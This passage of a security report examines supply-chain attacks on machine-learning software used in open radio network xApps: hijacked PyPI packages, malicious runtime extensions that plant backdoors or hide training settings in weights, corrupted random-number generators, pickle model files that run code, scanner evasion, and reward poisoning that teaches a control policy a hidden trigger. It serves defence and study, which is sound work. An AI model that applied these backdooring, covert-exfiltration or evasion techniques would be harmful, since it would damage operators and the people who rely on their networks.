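To train the steering xApp's LSTM, a developer gives the framework past telemetry. The framework takes a small batch of it, computes the model's forecasts and measures their error, the loss *L*. It then works backwards through the network to find the gradient, which gives the direction in which each weight *w* would increase the error, and moves the weight a small step the other way:

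*w* ← *w* − *η* · ∂*L*/∂*w*

The learning rate *η* sets the size of the step. Training repeats this for many batches. Inference, the use of a finished model, is simpler. The framework loads the weights, combines them with new telemetry and returns a forecast. Many programs leave this job to software called a runtime, such as Microsoft's ONNX Runtime or Nvidia's TensorRT.

Malicious code in a framework such as PyTorch can read telemetry that the operator encrypts on disk and on the network, because the framework normally needs the decrypted data in memory for its calculations. Python also doesn't isolate the packages that a program loads from one another, so any of them can read the telemetry and the weights, or replace another package's functions with its own.

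Runtimes also let in outside code by design. *(A)iSpy* (Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) explains that no runtime can include support for every make of accelerator, so each one lets other companies register extensions. These extensions work directly on the runtime's memory, because copying the data across a protective boundary would lose the speed the accelerator is meant to provide.

### torchtriton and dependency confusion

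In December 2022, the daily test builds of PyTorch for Linux, known as nightlies, depended on a package called torchtriton. The PyTorch project kept this package on its own registry and had not claimed the name on PyPI. Someone else registered the name there and uploaded a malicious package. People who installed a nightly with pip between 25 and 30 December received the malicious version. The stable releases did not use torchtriton.

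This technique is called dependency confusion. The attacker only has to find a package name that a project uses privately but has not registered publicly, without stealing a password or breaking into a server. The PyTorch team's notice of 31 December 2022 explained that PyPI took precedence over the project's registry. More precisely, pip pools the candidates from every registry it is configured to use and by default takes the highest version, so an attacker can get a malicious package installed by giving it a high enough version number.

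The malicious code ran when a program imported the package. It collected environment variables, SSH keys and up to 1,000 files from the user's home directory, then sent them out as encrypted DNS queries, the lookups that normally turn a website's name into an address. PyTorch did not import the package by default, which probably protected many people who had installed it. The PyTorch team renamed the dependency and put a placeholder on PyPI under the old name.

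An operator that keeps its own xApp libraries on an internal registry has the same weakness if its build servers also search PyPI. The usual remedy is to point pip only at the internal registry and keep approved copies of public packages there.

### The hijacked releases of Lightning

The Lightning package, formerly PyTorch Lightning, supplies a ready-made training loop for PyTorch. On 30 April 2026 attackers published versions 2.6.2 and 2.6.3 on PyPI. By the time The Hacker News (2026) reported the attack, PyPI's administrators had quarantined the project.

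The malicious code started as soon as a program imported the package. According to Snyk's *lightning PyPI Compromise* (2026), it ran in the background, downloaded a JavaScript runtime and used it to launch an 11 MB credential stealer. The stealer looked for GitHub, npm and cloud credentials. It could also write files into the victim's code repositories and publish altered versions of the victim's npm packages. Lightning kept working normally, so a developer who imported it only to check the version number could have credentials stolen without seeing an error.

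*PYSEC-2026-508* (2026), an entry in OSV, an open database of software flaws, reproduces Lightning's own statement as last updated on 12 May. In it, Lightning confirms the two affected versions, recommends returning to 2.6.1 and tells users to replace all their credentials. The statement does not give an exposure time or explain how the attacker got in, which was still under investigation.

The entry also lists the affected package as pytorch-lightning, an older package that is still available separately. Snyk found that package clean and identified lightning as the infected one. An operator whose scanner relied only on this entry would search for the wrong package.

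Snyk reports that automated scanners flagged the releases within about 18 minutes of publication. Costa's *Anatomy of the Lightning PyPI compromise*, written for the security company Safety, reports that PyPI quarantined them within hours. Neither source gives the exact length of time the releases were available. Between 13:13 and 14:07 UTC, users opened four reports on the project's GitHub page, but the warnings did not stay visible because an account normally used for the project's automated tasks closed each one within minutes. A maintainer replied at 14:11.

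The evidence suggests that the attacker used a stolen publishing token. Lightning's normal pipeline publishes three related packages within seconds of each other, but the attacker published only one. Costa also found that the malicious files came from a machine with different versions of Python and the packaging tools, and that GitHub had no matching releases. The pipeline published with a long-lived token, and Snyk considers it almost certain that the attacker used that token to upload directly. Costa, however, says that the records fit a leaked token, a hijacked maintainer account or a compromised workstation equally well.

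According to Snyk, the project tried to release a genuine 2.6.2 in March, but publishing failed, and a user complained in April that the version was missing. This may have helped the attacker, because anyone waiting for 2.6.2 had little reason to be suspicious when a release with that number appeared.

The Python Developer Tooling Handbook points out that trusted publishing, which one of Lightning's sister packages already used, would have stopped such an upload. But somebody was also misusing the project's GitHub service account that afternoon, so the attacker might have tried to hijack the pipeline instead, as happened at LiteLLM in October. Snyk thinks branch protection probably blocked the attacker's attempts to change code directly.

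### How Lightning reached another company's software

The same day, Intercom, which sells customer-messaging software, discovered that attackers had published malicious versions of two of its developer packages. According to the security firm Socket, cited in VPNCentral's *PyTorch Lightning and Intercom packages hit by credential-stealing supply chain attack*, Intercom traced the problem to a local installation of pyannote-audio, a speech-processing package, which had brought in the infected Lightning as a transitive dependency.

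Intercom's *Investigation continues*, a series of status updates, confirms that the packages were hijacked but does not name Lightning as the cause. Intercom revoked the Apple certificate used to sign its iOS software because the attackers might have copied it, though it found no sign of misuse. It reported no unauthorised access to customer data.

If Socket's account is right, the theft moved in one day from a machine learning package to software that another company ships to its customers. An infection at a company that writes xApps could reach operators in the same way.

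### (A)iSpy, a malicious runtime extension

Lightning's attackers used the framework to find passwords, whereas Rahaman and colleagues examined what an attacker could do with the model. They assume that the attacker publishes or hijacks a runtime extension, for example under a name close to that of a well-known accelerator package, and the victim installs it for speed. The extension runs with the user's ordinary permissions. For the two main attacks, it contains a secret shared in advance with a partner outside the victim's organisation.

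The first main attack makes a very small amount of poisoned training data effective. Attackers who can add samples to public datasets usually control well under 0.1% of them, while a conventional backdoor needs 5% to 10%. In (A)iSpy the partner adds a faint secret pattern to a poisoned image. During training the extension compares each image with the pattern. When it finds a match, it enlarges the gradient from that image and replays it in later batches. In simplified form, the weights then follow

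*g* = *g*(clean images) + *λ* · *g*(poisoned image)

where *λ* is large enough for one image to outweigh its tiny share of the data. A single poisoned image made the backdoor work more than 97% of the time on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, three standard image collections. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so one image is 0.002% of the set.

The other main attack steals the training settings, such as the learning rate and batch size, which take companies weeks of computing time to find. The extension can hide these settings in the finished weights, where the partner can read them if the company publishes the model. It can also train a language model to answer particular questions with ordinary words that encode the settings. The partner recovered every bit correctly in all 19 combinations of model and dataset.

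Both attacks take place in the runtime but corrupt the weights, so the model stays corrupted after the developer removes the extension. Only a smaller experiment leaves the weights clean. In that experiment, the extension alters the logits, the model's raw scores, during inference before the program turns them into an answer, and the attack needs no outside partner.

The data an extension can access depends on the runtime. ONNX Runtime's training mode exposes the gradients and weights to a registered extension. PyTorch gives access to them through hooks, which are functions that a program attaches to particular steps of the calculation. A TensorRT plugin receives only the inputs of its own operation. Rahaman and colleagues built the attack for ONNX Runtime training and for TensorRT inference. They describe the overhead as negligible, and five malware scanners did not detect it. Nobody has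 reported such an extension in real use.

Package signing and reproducible builds, in which independent parties rebuild a package and compare the results, establish which package the victim installed but not how it affects calculations. An operator can reduce exposure by allowing only extensions on a short approved list, since an xApp that runs on one kind of accelerator rarely needs more than one extension. This helps against lookalike packages, but not against a hijacked release of an approved package.

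### Corrupted random numbers

Machine learning uses random numbers to set initial weights, shuffle data and generate images. Most frameworks take them from a pseudorandom number generator, an algorithm that turns a starting value, called the seed, into a long sequence that looks random. The same seed always gives the same sequence, so whoever controls the seed or the generator can predict every number.

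You, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DiffusionHijack*, used this to control image generators. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by the user's text prompt. With a common type of sampler, no further randomness enters along the way, so the image *x* is completely determined by the starting noise *z* and the prompt *c*:

*x* = *f*(*z*, *c*)

The function *f* contains the model's weights. The assumed attacker plants code in a Python package, container image or model script, and this code replaces the function that supplies *z*. The weights remain identical to the official release.

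The team tested Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5 and SDXL. When the attacker knew the prompt in advance, the victim's program reproduced the chosen image exactly in 100 trials, scoring 1.00 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical. When the attacker didn't know the prompt, the images scored only 0.222 to 0.279 against the attacker's target, compared with 0.066 to 0.109 for unrelated noise. The abstract says the attack works independently of the user's prompt, which is true only of this weaker influence.

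You et al. also exaggerate in calling the attack inherently undetectable. An audit of the weights would find nothing, as they say, but a hash of the installed library files would reveal the change. The simplest version also feeds the model the same noise every time, so submitting one prompt with two different seeds would produce the same picture.

Their defence takes the starting noise from a quantum random number generator, a device that measures an unpredictable physical process. With this defence, similarity on Stable Diffusion 1.5 fell from 1.00 to 0.183. It uses about 400 MB of memory and adds less than a millisecond per image. The quantum hardware may matter less than getting the numbers from outside the corrupted library, because any trusted outside source would break the attacker's control over *z*. As described, the defence supplies only the starting noise, so a sampler that adds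 fresh noise at every step would still get that noise from the corrupted generator.

*One RNG to Rule Them All* (Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi, 2026) surveys where training uses random numbers and collects earlier research on what a corrupted generator could do. An attacker who controls the order of the training data can slow learning or insert a backdoor, and one who controls the initial weights can make the model less accurate. The most relevant case for operators is differential privacy, which adds noise during training so that nobody can reconstruct individual records from the trained model. An attacker who can predict the noise may be able to undo that protection, which would matter if an operator had trained on subscribers' movements.

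Prabhu and colleagues propose RNGGuard, a tool that finds the calls to random functions in a library's source code and replaces insecure ones while the program runs. On PyTorch this added a moderate delay. A second version also runs statistical tests on the numbers, at a significant cost in speed that testing only some of them reduces. One such test, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, measures the largest gap between the distribution of the numbers drawn, *F*ₙ, and the expected one, *F*:

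*D* = max |*F*ₙ(*x*) − *F*(*x*)|

A large *D* exposes a badly skewed generator, but not one that uses a good algorithm with a seed the attacker knows, because that generator's numbers have the right distribution. The replacement approach is better in that case, provided the attacker cannot also tamper with RNGGuard.

### Which defences catch which attacks

An operator might compare the hash of the weights, lock every dependency to a version and hash, run the model in a second independent runtime, and cut the program off from the network and from files it does not need. The table applies these four checks to the cases above. The entries for the laboratory attacks are inferred from how each attack works, since nobody appears to have tested all four checks against them.

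| Case | Hash of the weights | Locked dependencies | Second runtime | Restricted network and files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| torchtriton | Misses | Stops it, if the lock predates the attack | Misses | Stops it, if the rules cover DNS |
| Lightning | Misses | Stops it, if the lock predates the attack | Misses | Stops it, unless the rules allow GitHub |
| (A)iSpy in training | Misses | Stops only a later swap | Misses | Misses |
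| (A)iSpy in inference | Misses | Stops only a later swap | Catches it, if the test includes an altered output | Misses |
| Corrupted noise in image generation | Misses | Stops only a later swap | Usually misses | Misses |
| Corrupted randomness in training | Misses | Stops only a later swap | Misses | Misses |

Checking the hash of the weights doesn't detect any of the attacks in the table. An attack during inference leaves the weights unchanged, and an attack during training corrupts them before the developer computes the hash, so the operator's copy still matches.

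Locked dependencies do best against the two real attacks, but a lock file preserves whatever its author installed. Snyk found a public lock file that had recorded the hash of the malicious Lightning 2.6.3 before PyPI removed that version. Anyone installing from that file would have requested the malicious version by its exact hash. A developer who picks a malicious extension on the first day and then locks it has the same problem. Locking also suits nightly builds poorly, since people use them to get the newest code.

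Whether restricting network access prevents credential theft depends on which connections the rules block. A rule that blocked web connections but left DNS open would have let torchtriton send out the files it stole. Lightning's malware downloaded its JavaScript program from GitHub, and according to Snyk the wider campaign sent stolen data to public repositories in the victims' own GitHub accounts. A strict rule is much less disruptive for a running xApp, which does not need GitHub, than for a build server, which commonly does. (A)iSpy avoids network connections altogether and carries its information out in the model's weights or answers.

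A second runtime is the only one of the four that looks at what the calculation produces. The operator runs the same weights on the same input in, say, PyTorch and ONNX Runtime, and raises an alarm when the outputs differ by more than a small tolerance *τ*:

|*y*₁ − *y*₂| > *τ*

The tolerance is necessary because two uncompromised runtimes round numbers slightly differently. An attacker can avoid detection by keeping each change below *τ*, though such a change would usually be too small to matter for a load forecast. The check also fails if both runtimes share the corrupted part, such as a numerical library or an accelerator driver. It cannot detect a backdoor in the weights either, because both runtimes will compute the same wrong output.

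Comparing images from two runtimes is a poor way to detect a corrupted random number generator. If the tester gives both runtimes the same noise, the corrupted generator never runs and the images match, but if each runtime draws its own noise, the images differ even when nothing is wrong. Repeating one prompt in the suspect runtime is a better way to check whether its generator produces the same noise every time.

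The operator does not have to check every output. If it compares a random fraction *q* of them and the attacker alters *k*, the chance of catching at least one is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ

An operator that checks 1% of outputs has a 63% chance of catching at least one of 100 altered forecasts, but only about a 10% chance if ten were altered. This assumes that the changes are larger than the tolerance and that the corrupted runtime cannot tell which outputs the operator will compare, so a separate program should choose them.

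### A corrupted runtime under the traffic-steering xApp

The steering LSTM is a good candidate for the second-runtime check. It normally uses no random numbers after training, so two uncompromised runtimes should give nearly identical forecasts. It is also small, so running it twice should fit within the xApp's one-second limit. The image-generator attack has no direct equivalent for the LSTM, although corrupted random numbers could still affect its training.

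A corrupted runtime could raise or lower the forecast for cells and times the attacker chose. The container's signature would be valid, the weights would have the expected hash, network traffic would look normal, and each forecast would look plausible on its own. The operator would see slow service in some cells but would have nothing to connect it to the runtime.

Comparing forecasts with what later happened would expose only some of these changes. If the runtime falsely reports that a full cell is about to empty, the cell stays full and the error shows up within minutes. If it falsely reports that a quiet cell is about to fill, the xApp moves phones away, the cell stays quiet, and the log looks as it would after a successful intervention. To find that error, the operator could occasionally suspend steering in a randomly chosen cell for a few minutes and compare the forecast with the actual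 load, though some users would have a worse connection when the forecast was right.

Retraining may fix poisoned weights, but it does not help if the fault is in the runtime. The new model will go wrong in the same cells, while the old weights will behave normally on a server rebuilt from known clean packages. An operator that does not rebuild the server could keep retraining for months without fixing the problem.

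Leaks are harder to see because the forecasts can stay accurate. The runtime reads whatever telemetry the xApp reads, which in some designs includes data on individual phones. If the xApp can open outside connections, a corrupted runtime could send this data out over them. Network restrictions would stop that, but the runtime could still hide data in the last digits of the forecasts for another program to collect. At one forecast a second, hiding one bit in each forecast would leak 86,400 bits a day. A 5G cell's identity takes 36 bits, so that is enough for 2,400 cell identities, or a fairly detailed record of where a few people went.

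No published experiment has done this to an xApp, and the attacker would still need a program that could read the forecasts and send data outside the network. The second-runtime check might miss it, since changes in the last digits look like rounding errors. Rounding every forecast to the precision that the steering decision needs, before any other program reads it, would remove most of the hidden data and should barely reduce accuracy.

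## Model files that run code when they are loaded

Attackers can corrupt the runtime that executes a model, but they can also put malicious code in the model file itself. Some file formats allow this code to run on the machine that opens the file, before the model produces any output.

### Why opening a pickle file can run code

To use a model, a program needs its weights and its architecture, meaning the layers and the connections between them. A language model also needs a tokenizer, which splits text into pieces and gives each piece a number, and a prompt template, which arranges instructions and user messages in the format the model was trained on. Some files hold everything a program needs to rebuild the model, while others hold only the weights, and the user has to get the architecture code elsewhere.

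Pickle can save almost any Python object. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the object, and Python carries them out one by one. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risky instructions into three groups: those that import a function from Python's libraries, those that call it, and those that alter an object already in memory. Harmless models use them too, for example to import the function that builds a tensor (a block of numbers), call it with the right dimensions and attach the result to a layer.

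An attacker uses the same instructions with a different function. The file imports the function that passes commands to the operating system, then calls it with a command the attacker chose. The command runs with the permissions of the program that opened the file. Loading can then continue and produce a working model, so the user may notice nothing.

PyTorch's usual format is a ZIP archive with a pickle file inside. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, each with more than 1,000 downloads a month, and found pickle-based models in 929 of them (9.3%). The publishers included OpenAI, Nvidia and IBM, and the most popular of these models had 7.2 million downloads a month.

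### Formats that store only numbers

Safetensors, the best-known alternative, stores blocks of numbers with their names, types and dimensions. It contains no instructions for the loader to carry out, so opening the file should not run code unless the loader has a flaw.

That protects only the weights file, and only against code execution. The weights may still contain a backdoor, and an attacker can tamper with the other files in the download. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) lists malicious adapters (small add-on weight files that adjust a model), unsafe model code and altered tokenizers among the risks. Malicious code that defines the model's architecture can do anything a malicious pickle file can. Swapping two entries in a tokenizer would give the model the wrong word whenever either one appeared, and a changed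 prompt template could add an instruction to every request.

A complete model can be unsafe even if it does not use pickle. TensorFlow's own format describes the model as a graph of operations, some of which can read files or use the network. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, tested four published attacks that misuse such operations, including one that gives the attacker a command line on the victim's machine. ONNX, a format that many frameworks can read, is more restrictive because it allows only a limited set of mathematical operations. Some models therefore cannot be converted to ONNX, and those that can are better suited to inference than to further training.

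### The defaults in PyTorch and on Hugging Face

For years PyTorch's loading function, torch.load, used plain pickle by default. PyTorch's notice to developers, *BC-Breaking Change*, called this inherently unsafe and cited an attack by an intern at ByteDance, the Chinese technology company. Since version 2.6, torch.load has defaulted to weights_only=True, which still reads pickle but refuses any import outside a short list of permitted functions and types.

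According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026), the restricted reader in PyTorch versions before 2.10.0 had a flaw that let a crafted file corrupt memory and potentially run code even with the setting on. The documentation for PyTorch's *torch.load* still carries a warning never to load data from an untrusted source.

The PyTorch version also affects the safety of libraries that call torch.load. OSV's *GHSA-69w3-r845-3855* (2026) describes a function in Hugging Face's Transformers library that called torch.load without asking for the restricted setting. PyTorch 2.6 and later use that setting by default, but on older versions a malicious file could run code. An operator should therefore check which PyTorch version each xApp container includes and whether the vendor's code turns the restriction off.

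Vendors sometimes have a legitimate reason to turn off strict loading, because it rejects some harmless models. Kellas and colleagues built *PickleBall* (2025), which works out a separate list of permitted functions for each machine learning library. It still rejected 51 of 252 harmless models, including 36 from YOLO, a popular family of models for detecting objects in images.

Transformers has long run Python files from a model's repository only if the user sets an option called trust_remote_code. Models with new architectures often need that option, so a user who wants to try one has to accept the risk or read the code.

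Hugging Face lets people publish pickle files and scans them. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) compared it with Kaggle, PyTorch Hub, TensorFlow Hub and Keras Hub, and found that only Hugging Face documented any scanning. It runs PickleScan, the general antivirus program ClamAV and commercial scanners from Protect AI and JFrog, then labels each file with the most severe result.

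### "Safe" settings that failed

Digregorio and colleagues also studied the frameworks TensorFlow, Keras, PyTorch, scikit-learn and XGBoost. They looked for flaws in the safe_mode setting in Keras and in Skops, a format for scikit-learn models. Developers had presented both as secure ways to share a complete model. Both describe the model in JSON, a plain text format that cannot run code, but the team found three flaws in each that let a crafted file run code.

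Most of the flaws arose when the loader turned names in the file's text into working Python objects. In a Keras file, the team replaced the name of a layer with the name of a function that runs system commands, and Keras imported and ran the function. The developers responded by limiting imports to trusted modules, mainly Keras's own. The team got around this by having the file call an internal Keras function that turned safe mode off partway through loading. The remaining Keras flaw was that Keras ignored safe_mode=True for files in the older HDF5 format and gave no warning.

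Skops asks the user to approve any unfamiliar types in a file before loading it. In two of its flaws, Skops checked one name and then used another. In the third, a Skops tool that writes model documentation used joblib, which relies on pickle, to open any file that was not a ZIP archive.

The developers had fixed all six flaws by Keras 3.11.3 and Skops 0.13.0, but many users are slow to update. After the first Keras fix, versions from 2023 still had far more downloads than most newer ones. Google's security team at first declined to treat the HDF5 problem as a vulnerability and told the researchers not to rely on safe_mode for that level of protection because "models are code".

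The team surveyed 53 people who had shared or loaded models, most of them machine learning specialists. Their average comfort with loading a shared Keras model, on a scale of 1 to 10, rose from 4.5 with safe mode off to 7.8 with it on. The number worried about code execution fell from 44 to 8. For PyTorch's weights_only setting, average comfort rose from 5.9 to 7.0. Some of this confidence was reasonable, since safe mode blocked the simplest attack. But 39 of the 53 said they would feel more comfortable loading a model from a hub such as Hugging Face, and the team's tests of Hugging Face's scanners give less reason for that confidence.

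Several weeks after the flaws became public, the team uploaded its six attack files to Hugging Face with permission. The two files that exploited Skops's name checks received the label "Safe" because none of the scanners supported the format. PickleScan also relied on the file name, so it recognised a malicious pickle file ending in .pkl but reported "not a pickle" when the same file ended in .skops or .json. Harmless Keras models that contained a custom function received the label "Unsafe".

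### The fake Alibaba packages

In May 2025 attackers hid malicious code in PyTorch model files and distributed them inside three Python packages, according to the trade news site Information Security Buzz, which summarised findings by the security firm ReversingLabs. The packages, aliyun-ai-labs-snippets-sdk, ai-labs-snippets-sdk and aliyun-ai-labs-sdk, appeared on PyPI on 19 May. They posed as a kit for using Alibaba's AI services but had no working features. They were removed within 24 hours, after about 1,600 downloads.

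Each package had a start-up script that loaded a model file containing a data stealer. The stealer collected details of the logged-in user, the machine's network address and the settings file for Git, the standard tool for tracking code changes. It also looked up the name of the victim's organisation in the settings of AliMeeting, a meeting app popular in China, so the attackers were probably targeting Chinese developers.

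Many security tools treated model files as data and did not scan them for code. The Python script was unlikely to raise suspicion, since AI packages often load models. Some versions also disguised the malicious code with Base64, a common way of writing data as text. ReversingLabs caught the packages because it had extended its tools to read model files.

PyTorch's restricted loading would not necessarily have stopped this attack. It protects people who use their own code to open an untrusted file. Here the attackers also wrote the code that opened the file, so they could have turned the restriction off or used pickle directly.

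### How model scanners work

The simplest scanners read a pickle file's instructions without running them and compare the functions it imports with a list. ModelScan has a list of forbidden functions, Fickling has a list of permitted ones, and PickleScan uses both. This approach is weak because the same function can be harmless or dangerous depending on its use. For example, many YOLO models import getattr, a standard Python function that looks up a named part of an object. Attackers can use it too, but scanners that forbid it raise false alarms on harmless models.

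Lists of forbidden functions also miss attacks that use an unlisted function with the same effect. Ali and Case tested 15 such substitutions. ModelScan caught 7 and PickleScan caught 11. Attackers can also pack the file in a way that the framework can open but the scanner cannot. All four static scanners in the test missed malicious files in joblib's five compressed formats.

Qin and colleagues found another gap in the scanners. Pickle lets a file refer to a function by its number in a registry in memory. A malicious file can change the registry and then import the function by number, so the dangerous function's name never appears in the import instruction. ModelScan missed both of the team's test files. PickleScan flagged them, but only because they used the registry. Fickling failed to read them.

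Other tools load the model on an isolated machine and watch what it does. ModelShield, which Ali and Case built, records requests to the operating system, such as opening a file or connecting to a server, and works out which ones the model caused. It then looks for sequences that match known attacks, such as reading a private key and sending out a similar amount of data. Disguising the code helps an attacker much less here, because the code must still act to do harm. ModelShield caught all 29 evasion techniques in the test, although the team had built 25 of the samples to read a private key, which the tool can observe.

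A tool of this kind misses code that does not act during the test. Ali and Case later found 41 malicious models on Hugging Face. In 19 of them, the code ran only when someone used the model, so a test that only loaded the file would have missed it. Even a longer test could miss code that acts only on a certain date or in response to a certain input.

DITTO, a tool from Qin and colleagues, combines the two approaches. It simulates loading without carrying out the risky steps, then asks a language model whether the behaviour in the relevant part of the record looks malicious.

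### Missed attacks and false alarms

The table gives the results of two tests from 2026. Ali and Case used the collection published with PickleBall, which has 84 malicious and 252 harmless models. Qin and colleagues used 92 malicious and 959 harmless models, including almost all of the malicious ones from the PickleBall collection.

| Scanner | Method | Missed, Ali and Case | False alarms, Ali and Case | Missed, Qin and colleagues | False alarms, Qin and colleagues |
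|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Forbidden list | 10.7% | 6.3% | 8.4% | 4.9% |
| PickleScan | Both lists | 6.0% | 6.3% | 0% | 28.7% |
| Fickling | Permitted list | 97.6% | 100% | 1.2% | 99.5% |
| ModelAudit | Static reading | 2.4% | 36.1% | Not tested | Not tested |
| ModelShield | Runs the model | 44.0% | 0% | Not tested | Not tested |
| DITTO | Simulated loading and a language model | Not tested | Not tested | 0% | 0.7% |

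The two results for Fickling differ too much to trust either one. The teams counted failures differently, which may explain some of the gap. Qin and colleagues left out any file that a scanner could not process, which makes ModelScan look better because it could not process a fifth of the files.

ModelShield's 44% makes the tool look less effective than it is. Of the 37 files it missed, 23 ran without doing anything harmful, and 16 of those only printed a message. Another nine needed Windows or software missing from the test machine. The PickleBall study had found a similar pattern in ModelTracer, an earlier tool that runs the model. ModelTracer missed 40 of the 84 malicious files and raised no false alarms.

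DITTO has the best figures, but they come from its developers' own benchmark and depend on the language model it uses. When the team replaced the default model with GPT-4.1-nano, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files. With Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, it made no mistakes. An attacker could also write text in the file to mislead the language model. The one such attempt the team described failed, but a single attempt is weak evidence that others would fail too.

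False alarms matter more when malicious files are rare. If a share *π* of files is malicious, and a scanner misses a fraction *m* of those and wrongly flags a fraction *f* of the rest, the share of its alarms that are real is

*R* = *π*(1 − *m*) / (*π*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *π*)*f*)

Ali and Case ran the static scanners on 10,000 models from their hub scan. The scanners flagged 565, and a manual check confirmed 8 as malicious, so the share of malicious models, *π*, was at least 0.08%. If *π* were 0.08% and PickleScan raised false alarms as often as in the test by Qin and colleagues, only about 0.3% of its alarms would be real. Even DITTO, with a false alarm rate of 0.7%, would raise roughly nine false alarms for each real one.

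False alarms are a serious problem for a hub with millions of files, but much less so for an operator that installs ten models a year. PickleScan would wrongly flag about three of them, and an engineer could look into each one. An operator can therefore use a much stricter scanner than Hugging Face can.

### Malicious models on public hubs

Ali and Case scanned 145,000 models uploaded between 25 March and 5 May 2026. They confirmed that 41 of the 105,000 on Hugging Face were malicious, or about one in 2,600, and found none among 30,000 on ModelScope and 10,000 on Kaggle. They kept scanning Hugging Face until 19 August and found 105 more among 224,164 models. These counts are probably low, since ModelShield had found only five of the eight malicious models in the 10,000-model sample.

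Most of the 146 finds may be experiments or demonstrations; Ali and Case describe only four as real-world malware. One of these was presented as a Qwen2 language model, which should have about 300 MB of weights, but its file was 10.2 kB. When a program loaded it, it connected to an outside server and gave the attacker a command line on the machine. It used an old PyTorch archive format that some scanners cannot read, and it was downloaded 108 times in the three days before ModelShield flagged it. Checking the file size would have exposed it, and PyTorch's current default should have blocked it from loading.

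Another was disguised as an adapter and sent information about the machine to outside servers. The remaining two were disguised as versions of the well-known language models MiniLM and Llama. ModelShield found them within one and three hours of upload, but the fake MiniLM already had 126 downloads, some probably automated.

Commercial scanners report far larger numbers. According to Digregorio and colleagues, Protect AI had flagged 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 models by April 2025. Given the false alarm rates above, these issues deserve a closer look but can't all be counted as attacks.

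### Unmodified weights with an altered wrapper

In most applications, a small program called a wrapper uses settings from a metadata file to build a language model's prompt and format its reply before users see it. Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026), in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, tested whether an attacker could change what users see by altering only the wrapper and the metadata file.

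They hid a marker in the wrapper *W* and put two codes, *a* and *h*, in the metadata. The wrapper changes the answer only if both of these conditions hold:

HMAC(*k*, marker) = *a* and SHA-256(*N*(*W*)) = *h*

HMAC is a hash that depends on a secret key *k*, so nobody can compute it without the key. *N*(*W*) is the wrapper's text without comments and extra spaces. The first condition ties the change to the attacker's key, and the second disables it if anyone edits the wrapper's code. A reviewer who opens only the metadata file sees two meaningless strings.

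The team tried five variants of the setup on each of 15 language and vision-language models, and the condition worked as designed in all 75 combinations. On the five models in the main test, the altered output appeared in 91% to 100% of cases, and the extra code added less than 0.5% to the running time. With each of four defences in place, including scanners for the wrapper and the metadata, the altered output still appeared in 68% to 82% of cases.

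The changes were deliberately mild. Adding a banner or disclaimer worked every time, but reordering a list of recommendations worked only 17% of the time, mainly because many answers contained no list. The underlying answers stayed largely intact, and accuracy on one sentiment test fell from 91.3% to 90.8%, so an operator that measured only accuracy could easily miss the attack.

A program that formats answers can obviously change them, so the experiment is more useful as a test of signing. One of the four defences was a signature that covered the weights and packages but not the wrapper or metadata. With this defence, the altered output still appeared in 75% to 82% of cases. The signature probably did not cause even that modest reduction, since it did not cover the files that the attacker had changed. Signing the whole bundle blocks the attack, provided that the signer started with a clean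 copy.

The secret key makes the attack less practical than it looks from the percentages. The key is not in the published files, so someone has to supply it on the machine that runs the wrapper, for example as an environment variable. Arif and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot run other code there, so an outsider who only uploads files to a hub would need another way to deliver the key. An insider or a contractor who sets up the system could supply it much more easily.

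### Model files in telecom systems

These hub surveys do not sort models by industry, so they give no count of telecom models. The general models that telecom companies adapt, such as Nvidia's Nemotron family, are a better guide. Qin and colleagues list Nvidia among the publishers of pickle files in their survey. One Nvidia file, which may not be a Nemotron model, had 1.5 million downloads a month and was the most popular file that Hugging Face had marked "caution". NeMo, Nvidia's toolkit for building AI models, can also pack a pickle file inside its own archive format, so an operator cannot tell from the file name alone whether a download contains pickle.

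The vendor doesn't need pickle's flexibility to save the steering LSTM. PyTorch's usual save method produces a pickle file, but an LSTM is a standard layer, so its weights can be stored in a safetensors file, and the whole model can usually be exported to ONNX. An operator can reasonably insist on one of these formats.

If the vendor keeps using pickle, malicious code in the file would run inside the xApp, as a corrupted runtime does, and could itself send handover commands to base stations. Blocking the container's outside connections would stop the attacker from getting a command line like the one the fake Qwen2 model provided, but would not stop the code from using the xApp's normal access to the network. Each retrained model is a new file, so an operator that scans only the first version would leave later ones unchecked.

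## A backdoored control model in an open radio network

A scanner or a strict loader may stop malicious code in a model file before it runs, but a backdoor in the weights contains no code. An attacker can train a backdoor into a model, and it will still work when the trigger appears, even if the file stores only numbers and is correctly signed. For an xApp, the trigger can be a pattern in the network's own telemetry.

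### How a control policy learns a hidden rule

The steering LSTM only makes forecasts, but in other xApps the model chooses the action. Developers often train such a model by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries actions, receives numerical rewards and gradually learns to choose the actions that earn the most reward over time. Researchers call the trained model a policy.

One common design, the deep Q-network (DQN), estimates *Q*(*s*, *a*), the total future reward to expect after taking action *a* when the telemetry is *s*. After each step, training moves this estimate closer to

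*r* + *γ* · max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)

Here *r* is the reward just received, *s*′ is the telemetry that follows, and the maximum is taken over the actions *a*′ available next. The discount *γ*, a little below 1, gives later rewards slightly less weight. After training, the xApp takes the action with the highest estimate.

Because the model learns only from rewards, an attacker who can change them can teach it a second rule. Suppose the reward is 0 for keeping service normal and −0.12 for degrading it. In some training steps, the attacker adds a chosen pattern to the telemetry and changes the rewards to −0.5 for keeping service normal and 0.5 for degrading it. Because the pattern appears only in those steps, the model learns to degrade service when the pattern is present and keep it normal otherwise.

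In *How to Poison an xApp*, Lacava, Maxenti and colleagues (2025) built xApps of this kind and ran them on Colosseum, a laboratory system that emulates mobile networks with real radio hardware. The xApps divided radio capacity among slices, the portions of a network reserved for particular services or tenants. The poisoned versions were meant to favour one tenant. The attack succeeded up to 90% of the time, and in the live emulated network it cut users' throughput by 87% on average. This is the best evidence so far that a backdoored xApp can do serious damage, though the network had no real customers.

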